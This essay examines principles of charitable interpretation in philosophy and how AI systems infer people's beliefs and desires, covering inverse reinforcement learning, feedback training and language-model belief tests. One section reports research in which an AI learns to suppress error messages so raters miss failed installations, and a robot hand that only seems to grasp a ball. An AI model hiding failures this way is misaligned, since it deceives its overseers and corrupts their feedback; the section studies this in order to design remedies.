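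Hardy, who has no particular skill in mathematics, mutters, "There are that many of them." He might mean that there are 21 prime numbers between 100 and 200. This is true, and it follows from principles of arithmetic that he understands, so in one sense he has excellent reasons to believe it. But he has never worked it out. Siantonas answers that an interpreter should count only beliefs people hold because of their good reasons, not every belief their evidence supports. Otherwise, an interpreter who was better at mathematics could read her own conclusions into Hardy's mind, just as an interpreter with a laboratory report could read its results into Ines's.

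In the remaining case, Suzy's host at the party, John, also tells her that the beanbag that looks blue is really red. She ignores him, and the next day she recalls "that one, which was red and in the middle". Two bags were in the middle, one red and one blue. John's testimony gave her more reason to believe that the blue one was red, but she formed her belief by looking at the red one. Ignoring John was unreasonable whichever bag she means, but seeing the red bag at least gave her a good basis for thinking it was red.

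Siantonas concludes that Williams's theory can handle these cases if reasonableness depends partly on where a belief came from and whether the believer's mind was working normally. This seems right, but it brings the theory closer to Williamson's, since knowledge depends on the same things. The important difference is that a false belief can be reasonable but can't be knowledge.

### Evidence before belief

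An interpreter who compares people's beliefs with their evidence must identify the evidence before knowing what they believe. The interpreter can't do this if, as Williamson holds, a person's evidence is what the person knows. In Siantonas's example, part of Williamson's evidence is that there are mountains in northern Italy. Since knowing something involves believing it, we couldn't give a complete list of Williamson's evidence without knowing some of his beliefs.

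Williamson's view of evidence could also bring back the preference for cautious readings. Ines knows that the well displays a notice, so this fact is part of her evidence, and her evidence supports it as strongly as it can support anything. She doesn't know that the water is safe, so that belief has weaker support. If we scored interpretations only by how strongly the evidence supported each belief, we would again read "brell" as "displays a notice".

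Lewis avoided the circle by describing evidence in physical terms. The light that reaches Ines's eyes is the same whatever she believes. But if the same light reached a villager who can't read, it would give him no reason to think the water was safe. Lewis could answer that the physical facts include their whole histories, and that Ines learned to read and the villager did not. The interpreter still has to explain how a pattern of light and such a history give someone a reason to believe one thing and not another.

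Colin McGinn started instead with experience, as Siantonas describes. McGinn imagined a brain in a vat, connected to a speech device, that says "There is a round red thing before me" whenever an electrode sends it a certain voltage. He thought that Davidson's method would interpret the sentence as a true claim about the voltage. On McGinn's own method, the interpreter uses facts about the brain's perceptual system to work out what it is experiencing, assumes that it generally trusts its experience, and concludes that it falsely believes there is a round red thing in front of it. This method allows for massive but reasonable error. However, an experience of a round red thing already represents the world as being a certain way, so its content also needs explaining.

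Williams explains that content through biological or other functions. An experience represents something round and red if it has the function of being produced by round red things, perhaps because of how the perceptual system evolved. We can then say what Ines perceives without first knowing her beliefs. But suppose an exact physical copy of Sally came together by chance in a universe with no other living things. Williams accepts that the copy's experiences would have no function and so would give it no reason to believe that anything round was in front of it, though he admits that resisting the opposite view takes him some effort.

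A follower of Williamson can reply that we can compare complete interpretations, each with its own account of what the subject knows and believes, without identifying the evidence first. This is like solving two equations with two unknowns together. McGlynn noted that Williamson doesn't aim to explain content entirely in other terms, so this isn't a vicious circle for him. But Williamson would still need a way to avoid favoring cautious readings.

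Real interpreters also often don't know what evidence a person has. Suppose someone sees Ines drink but doesn't know whether she read the notice. Her drinking was reasonable if she read it, but may have been reckless if she didn't. Williams, crediting Ed Elliott, points out in his blog post that even if the correct interpretation is the most reasonable one given all the facts, we can't infer that the unknown facts are probably those that make the person look most reasonable. So the interpreter has to find out whether Ines read the notice.

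### Which dispositions count

Siantonas's theory, which looks for the interpretation on which a person is best disposed to know, also leaves room for reasonable mistakes. On this theory, Ines can falsely believe that a poisoned well is safe, because reading notices is normally a good way to find out about wells. She isn't interpreted as having beliefs about arsenic, because looking at water is a bad way to find out about arsenic. Siantonas doesn't need to list her evidence first, because he can ask what dispositions she would have on each interpretation and how well they would lead her to knowledge. Unlike Williams, he doesn't count reasons for action when comparing interpretations, and he argues that this is no disadvantage. In Ines's case, he can rely on how she would correct herself about the notice, without considering why she drank.

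The difficulty is that we can describe the same disposition in many ways. Ines is disposed to trust safety notices, which usually gives her knowledge, but she is also disposed to trust forged notices, which never does. To interpret her correctly, Siantonas has to count the broader disposition and set aside the narrower one, which he does by giving priority to normal cases, which exclude forgeries. A defender of Williamson faced a similar problem in Jane's case, where they had to say which type of visual connection mattered.

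Williams needs a similar distinction between normal and abnormal circumstances, since Plantinga's standard concerns how well the mind works in normal ones. In reply to Dickie, Williams had to say that the demon's world is abnormal even for Sally, who lives there. So the difficulty of defining normality is no reason to prefer Williams's theory to Siantonas's.

The difficulty is greatest when deception lasts a long time. Suppose officials in another village have put up safety notices for years without testing any water. If "normal" meant "frequent", trusting the notices there would be normal but would never give anyone knowledge. On Siantonas's account, the officials' practice can still be abnormal, because putting up safety notices without knowing whether the water is safe needs a special explanation. The villagers can therefore mean "safe" by "brell" and be wrong about every well with a notice.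 But if the custom continues for centuries, and people come to use "brell" for any well with a notice, even one they know to be poisoned, the word has probably changed its meaning. Siantonas's theory can explain this change as the result of a new practice becoming normal, but we may not be able to work out when that happened by asking what needs special explanation.

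## A better-informed AI as interpreter of people

An AI system that plans trips, recommends purchases or runs errands has to work out what its user believes and wants, often from little more than the user's actions. Like the interpreter who had read the report on the wells, it may also have information the user has never seen, such as opening hours, traffic reports or test results. No published study appears to apply Williamson's principle to a machine that interprets people. Researchers in psychology and machine learning approached the problem through probability theory, so any likeness between their methods and the versions of charity has to be inferred from how the methods work.

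### The closed café

Suppose a woman leaves her office and walks to café A. The AI on her phone knows from the owner's notice that A is closed today. Before she set off, the AI gave a probability of 0.45 to her wanting A's coffee, 0.45 to her wanting coffee from café B, which is in the other direction, and 0.10 to her wanting a walk past A. It now has to revise these probabilities given where she went.

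Using Bayes' rule, the AI multiplies its earlier probability for each desire by the chance that someone with that desire would go to A, then divides by the sum of the three products. That chance depends on what she believes. If she wants A's coffee, she will very probably go there if she thinks it is open, but will hardly ever go if she knows it is closed. If she wants B's coffee or a walk, whether A is open makes no difference.

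| What she wants | Earlier probability | Chance of going to A if she knows it is closed | Chance of going to A if she thinks it is open | Result if the AI assumes she knows | Result if the AI assumes she thinks it is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's coffee | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 17% | 78% |
| B's coffee | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 17% | 4% |
| A walk past A | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 67% | 17% |

If the AI assumes that she knows what it knows, the probability that she wants a walk is 0.09 ÷ (0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0.09), or 67%. If it assumes that she thinks A is open, the probability that she wants A's coffee is 0.405 ÷ (0.405 + 0.0225 + 0.09), or 78%.

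Suppose she has not seen the notice. The AI that assumes she knows about the closure is right about the café and calculates correctly. Its only mistake is to credit her with a true belief she doesn't have. But to explain her walk given that belief, it has to credit her with a desire she doesn't have either. The mistake is also hard to discover, because an AI that thinks she already knows about the closure has no reason to mention it.

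As with the wells, agreement maximization and truth maximization encourage this mistake. Knowledge maximization does not, because she had no way of finding out about the closure. But none of the three favors attributing to her the false belief that A is open. To attribute that belief to her, the AI has to consider her evidence, as Lewis and Grandy recommended. For example, A was open every other time she went.

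An AI will often be unsure what someone has seen. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that she saw the notice, whatever she wants. The chance that she would go to A if she wanted its coffee is then 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.645, and the probability that she wants A's coffee, given that she went there, is 72%. Her walk is also evidence about what she saw. People who know that a café is closed seldom go to it, so the probability that she saw the notice falls from 30% to 10%.

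### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for learning what people want, infers their preferences from their choices by assuming that those choices are close to the best available. Mistakes were usually treated as random noise, but Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, objected that many are systematic. Someone with a lasting false belief will make the same poor choice repeatedly, and a program that treats mistakes as random may infer that the person prefers it.

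Their program used a person's path around a small map of restaurants to calculate the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and weaknesses, such as giving in to temptation. Suppose a man takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. If he was confident that the noodle shop was open, his path makes most sense if he likes noodles a lot. If he didn't think it was open, his path is no evidence of whether he likes noodles. So the program could not infer his preferences without taking his beliefs into account.

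Evans and colleagues also asked 40 people to explain this path in their own words. One wrote that the man was heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. Both the people and the program favored explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences over one in which he planned a detour to avoid the temptation of a donut shop.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), a larger study, compared the assumption that people know the facts with a model of what they can see. In its main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides the other parking space. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. The 16 participants judged that he most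 wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck was behind the building, although the scene contained no Mexican truck.

The researchers' model reaches the same judgment by multiplying four probabilities:

P(beliefs, desires and what he sees, given his actions) ∝ P(his actions, given his beliefs and desires) × P(his new beliefs, given his old ones and what he sees) × P(what he sees, given where he is) × P(his old beliefs, his desires and the situation)

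The third factor depends on lines of sight. The model assumes that he sees whatever isn't blocked from view and so forms true beliefs about it, but it doesn't assume this about what is behind the building. A rival model, TrueBelief, assumes that he always knows where every truck is. The researchers compared both models with people's average judgments in 73 scenes, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

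| Model | Match with judgments of desire | Match with judgments of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs depend on line of sight | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 |

TrueBelief could not match judgments about false beliefs, since it never attributes any. More tellingly, it also did worse on desires, as in the café. When the student walks past the Korean truck toward a Lebanese truck and then turns back, someone who assumes he knew the Lebanese truck was there has trouble explaining why he walked toward it.

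These figures measure how well each model matches other people's judgments, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no real desires. But the participants were better-informed interpreters too. They could see both trucks from the start, yet they didn't assume that the student could. People tend to project their own knowledge onto others, but here the building made the student's ignorance easy to notice.

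TrueBelief is close to truth maximization, restricted to the facts that matter for the task. The model based on line of sight is somewhat like Williamson's principle, because it credits the student with a true belief about a truck only when he has a way of knowing about it. But it also gives him false beliefs, which it needs to explain why he walked around the building, and in this respect it is more like Lewis's account of Karl. Evans and colleagues' program is less charitable than either model, since it began by treating a wide range of beliefs as equally likely, true or false, and then used the person's actions to infer which ones the person held.

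Baker and colleagues reversed the roles in a second experiment, where participants watched someone search for lunch but could not see where three food carts were. Participants knew which food he preferred and had to work out the carts' locations from his path. The model based on line of sight matched their answers closely (0.91), while TrueBelief matched them less well (0.63). The interpreters learned about the world by assuming that the searcher knew what was in front of him, much as the interpreter in the village learned from Tomas which wells were safe.

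### Raters who see only part of the work

Companies train many AI systems by asking people to compare two outputs from a system and say which is better. A program uses these choices to estimate what the raters value, and further training pushes the system to produce more of it. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of interpretation. Its usual version assumes that raters know everything that happened, so, like the AI in the café example, it attributes to them knowledge they don't have.

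*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when raters see only part of an AI's work. Suppose an AI has to install some software, and the rater sees only a log. A normal installation records an error message if it fails, but the AI can add an instruction that suppresses such messages. A rater who sees no message may think the AI probably never tried, and may prefer this to an obvious failure. A program that assumes the rater saw everything will conclude that the rater likes hidden failures.

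This training generally rewards work for how good it looks to the rater. Lang and colleagues proved that, if chance plays no part in what raters see, any resulting behavior that is not the best must have at least one of two faults compared with the best behavior. The first is that it looks better to raters and leads them to overrate the work more. The second is that it does less good and makes them underrate the work less. In their example of the second fault, an installer normally records nothing when it succeeds. If the rater takes silence to mean that the AI skipped the job, the AI will learn to produce long logs that the rater would rather not read.

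As a remedy, the researchers explored interpreting each choice in light of what the rater believed had happened. They tested this on four small simulated tasks where they knew the rater's beliefs exactly. In three, this method found the best behavior and the standard method did not. In the fourth, both methods produced an AI that hid errors. A successful installation left the same log whether or not the AI had suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices between logs could not show how much the rater minded the suppression. The researchers also acknowledge that one of the three successes was luck.

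Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop the remedy further. They start from an early experiment in which an AI was meant to make a simulated robot hand grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball. If the program interpreting the ratings takes into account that the raters thought they saw a grasp, it can infer that they value grasping and reward the AI only when the hand really grasps the ball.

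Their theory describes each piece of work by its features and gives every feature a value to the rater:

rater's score = sum of (feature as the rater believes it to be × value of the feature)

true worth to the rater = sum of (feature as it really is × value of the feature)

Their examples include a programmer who misses a security flaw. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose she gives 5 points to working code without flaws, and also gives 5 points to a working program with a flaw she doesn't notice. If the AI assumes she noticed the flaw, it will conclude that flaws don't bother her. If it knows she missed the flaw, it won't yet conclude anything about how much she minds flaws.

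Now suppose she scores another working program, notices a flaw in it and gives it −3. The AI that keeps track of what she noticed can work out that a flaw lowers a program's value to her by 8 points, and that the earlier program is really worth −3 to her as well. The AI that assumes she noticed both flaws has two programs with the same features and very different scores. If it averages the scores, it will conclude that a flaw lowers the value by only 4 points.

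So this method can work even if raters don't notice every flaw. But unless the AI has other information about their values, they must sometimes notice each kind of flaw that matters. If nobody can ever recognize a certain kind of flaw, feedback can't show how bad people would think it was.

Lang and Forré proposed using one AI model to represent what really happened and another to represent what the rater believes happened. The second model must share the rater's blind spots, because if it included a flaw that the rater missed, the flaw would be treated as a reason for the rater's approval. They suggested instructing a model to think about the work as a typical human evaluator would, or using an earlier, less capable version of the same model. If the only difference is that the rater can't see part of the work, hiding that part from the model may be enough. Their proposal is theoretical,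 and they did not test it. A less capable model may miss different things than a person does.

### Language models and other people's beliefs

These programs calculate probabilities for each belief and desire. An AI assistant built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, produces an answer from everything in the text it receives, usually without calculating such probabilities. Researchers therefore have to test whether it will keep a person's beliefs separate from its own information.

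In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) used 13,000 questions to test whether language models could distinguish belief from knowledge and fact. They later extended the test to 24 models. In some questions, a speaker said "I believe that" followed by a claim, and the model was asked whether the speaker believed the claim. The correct answer is yes even if the claim is false. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onward were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that", the drop for the newer models was only 1.6%.

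Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, explain the result for first-person beliefs by suggesting that the models were answering a different question. This is a better explanation than agreement maximization. The result looks like an extreme form of it, in which the interpreter refuses to attribute a false belief even to someone who has just expressed it, but a general policy of that kind would have affected Mary too. Nguyen and Salim gave ten models with downloadable weights 500 true and 500 false statements, each with 18 ways of expressing an attitude. Accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones with "I believe", and 50 points lower with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt" the gap reversed, and the models were 14 points worse at acknowledging doubts about true statements than about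 false ones.

Nguyen and Salim had another AI classify a sample of the models' written reasoning. It found that in 43% of the answers, the model had mainly checked whether the statement was true. On false statements, these answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. When the models were then told not to check the facts, their accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for the four phrases expressing positive belief, such as "I think" and "I am certain". Telling the models to check the facts lowered it from 48.3% to 37.2%.

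The models could therefore report a false belief but tended to assess it instead. This is partly excusable, since people rarely ask whether they believe what they have just said, and a model might reasonably treat the question as a request to check the claim. The same habit would do harm in an assistant that records what patients think is wrong with them. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models and used only single questions, not conversations.

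Keeping its own information separate from a person's beliefs is harder for an AI when the person hasn't said what they believe. Zhang (2026) tested this in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* by having models speak as characters in short scenes. In one, a character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. The model receives the Spanish sentence and a record of the languages the character speaks, and a companion then asks the character about the conversation.

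Zhang gave each of 480 scenes a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, for example with another object in another place. A character could mention the twin's fact only by guessing, so Zhang subtracted the rate of these mentions from the rate for the real fact. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, characters used information from speech in a language they didn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. For speech they couldn't hear, the figure was 72 points. Most of these models answered correctly when Zhang asked separately what the character could hear and understand.

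Hidden facts also affected what characters did. In four of the models, changing the hidden location shifted a character's choice between two places to search by 49 to 63 points. An AI that made the same mistake about a real person would predict that the woman looking for coffee would avoid a café she didn't know had closed.

Five of the six closed models that Zhang tested did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within about 1 point of the guessing level, Claude Opus 5.5 within 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro within 9. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when it had only the list of languages to go by, but fell to 3 when Zhang let it reason for longer. So current models can keep a character's information separate from their own. But a good result in one test format may not hold in another. When Zhang changed the general instructions, the character description, the layout of the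 scene record and the question all at once, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from under 1 to 13.

The most effective remedy was to withhold from the model whatever the character could not perceive. If an action was hidden, for instance, the model might read only that someone seemed to put something away. Across the 11 models and four kinds of hidden information, this reduced the average leak from 61 points to zero, and characters still used what they were entitled to know. Of all these methods, it comes closest to Williamson's standard, because the character gets all the facts within its reach and no others.

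Speaking as a character differs from interpreting someone. A model might reveal the mirror because novels often tell readers what the characters don't know, and Zhang found that models writing as the scene's author leaked almost as much. But an AI that simulates a person to predict what they will say or do would face the same problem. Lang and Forré's suggestion of instructing a model to think like a human evaluator may also fail, since many models in Zhang's study could identify what the character was unable to perceive but used it anyway.

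### What a person could have seen or learned

Zhang's remedy works because the game has a correct record of who can hear what. There is no such record for a woman on her way to a café, so the AI has to judge for itself whether she saw the notice. If it misjudges this, knowledge maximization won't correct the mistake.

Suppose the AI wrongly assigns a 95% probability to her having seen the notice, perhaps because her phone displayed it while she was talking to someone. The walk again becomes the most likely explanation, at 58%, and the probability that she wants A's coffee drops to 27%. An AI that follows Williamson's principle would make the same mistake. If she had seen the notice, her belief that A is closed would be knowledge, so the principle favors attributing that belief to her. An AI can use the principle to draw conclusions from a person's access to the facts, but it still has to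 find out what access the person has.

Small errors matter less. As the AI's estimate of the chance that she saw the notice rises from zero to 50%, the probability that she wants A's coffee falls only from 78% to 66%. The walk becomes the likelier explanation only when the AI is more than about 82% sure that she saw it. Lang and colleagues similarly proved that if an AI's model of raters' beliefs is slightly wrong, its estimate of their values will be only slightly wrong, provided that their feedback would have settled those values if the model had been exact.

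Judging access is difficult because people learn things in so many ways. An AI that tracks only the woman's line of sight will wrongly count her as having read a notice that she walked past without reading, or that is in a language she doesn't know. It will also overlook other ways she may know about the closure, such as hearing it from a colleague or knowing that A always closes on Mondays.

An AI can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a false belief to someone who knows the truth. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, describes older tests in which Ullman (2023) changed a well-known puzzle about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the original, someone who finds the bag believes the label because they can't see inside. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, an early model, solved the original puzzle but often answered that the person would still think the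 transparent bag contained chocolate. An AI that made this mistake about the café would keep telling people things they already knew.

The best protection is for the AI to remain uncertain about what people know, so that their behavior can correct it. Suppose the woman reaches A and tries the door. Someone who wants A's coffee and thinks A is open would try it with probability 0.95, and anyone else with probability 0.02. The AI that was 95% sure she had seen the notice should then raise its probability that she wants A's coffee from 27% to 90%. If it had been certain that she knew, it would have to treat her trying the door as a strange accident, and its probability would have started at 17% and stayed there.

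### Present beliefs and informed preferences

Once the AI has concluded that the woman wants coffee from A and thinks it is open, it can consider what she would choose if she knew A was closed. Perhaps she would go to B. This informed preference is distinct from her current beliefs and intentions. The AI needs to know her current belief to predict that she will walk to A, but it needs to know her informed preference to help her.

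An AI could confuse what she wants now with what she would want if she were better informed. If it treats her present choice as her informed preference, it may give her the fastest route to A, even though A is closed. If it assumes she already has her informed preference, it may conclude that she wants to go to B and misunderstand why she is walking the other way. The versions of charity concern only what she believes and wants now. An interpreter has no reason to attribute to her the belief that A is closed just because she would be better off knowing it.

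Lang and Forré's method keeps these questions apart. It uses what raters believed to work out what they value, then applies those values to what really happened to estimate how they would have rated the work if they had seen all of it. This assumes that learning the facts would not change their values, which is plausible for a programmer who missed a flaw she would have objected to, but less so for someone new to coffee who is still finding out what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a related case, in which a person's goals are fixed but the person is still learning how to achieve them. They prove that some methods can recover the goals from the person's behavior under certain assumptions, and that in other settings no such guarantee is possible.

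It is also unclear how much information an informed preference should reflect. If the woman knew only that A was closed, she might go to B. If she also knew that B had changed its supplier, she might go back to work. The AI could include every fact relevant to what she cares about, but the more facts it adds, the more its conclusion depends on its own judgment of what is relevant.

In the café case, the AI can avoid most of these difficulties by telling her that A appears to be closed and letting her choose. This respects both her present belief and her informed preference, and her reply will show whether she already knew. It also protects her if the AI is mistaken. She may have just phoned A and learned that it is opening after all, and an AI that sent her to B without telling her would have kept her from the coffee she wanted. Telling people the facts is harder when the facts are thousands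 of lines of computer logs, or a flaw that no rater would understand. The AI then still has to estimate what people would want if they knew, and it can't easily check the estimate by asking them.
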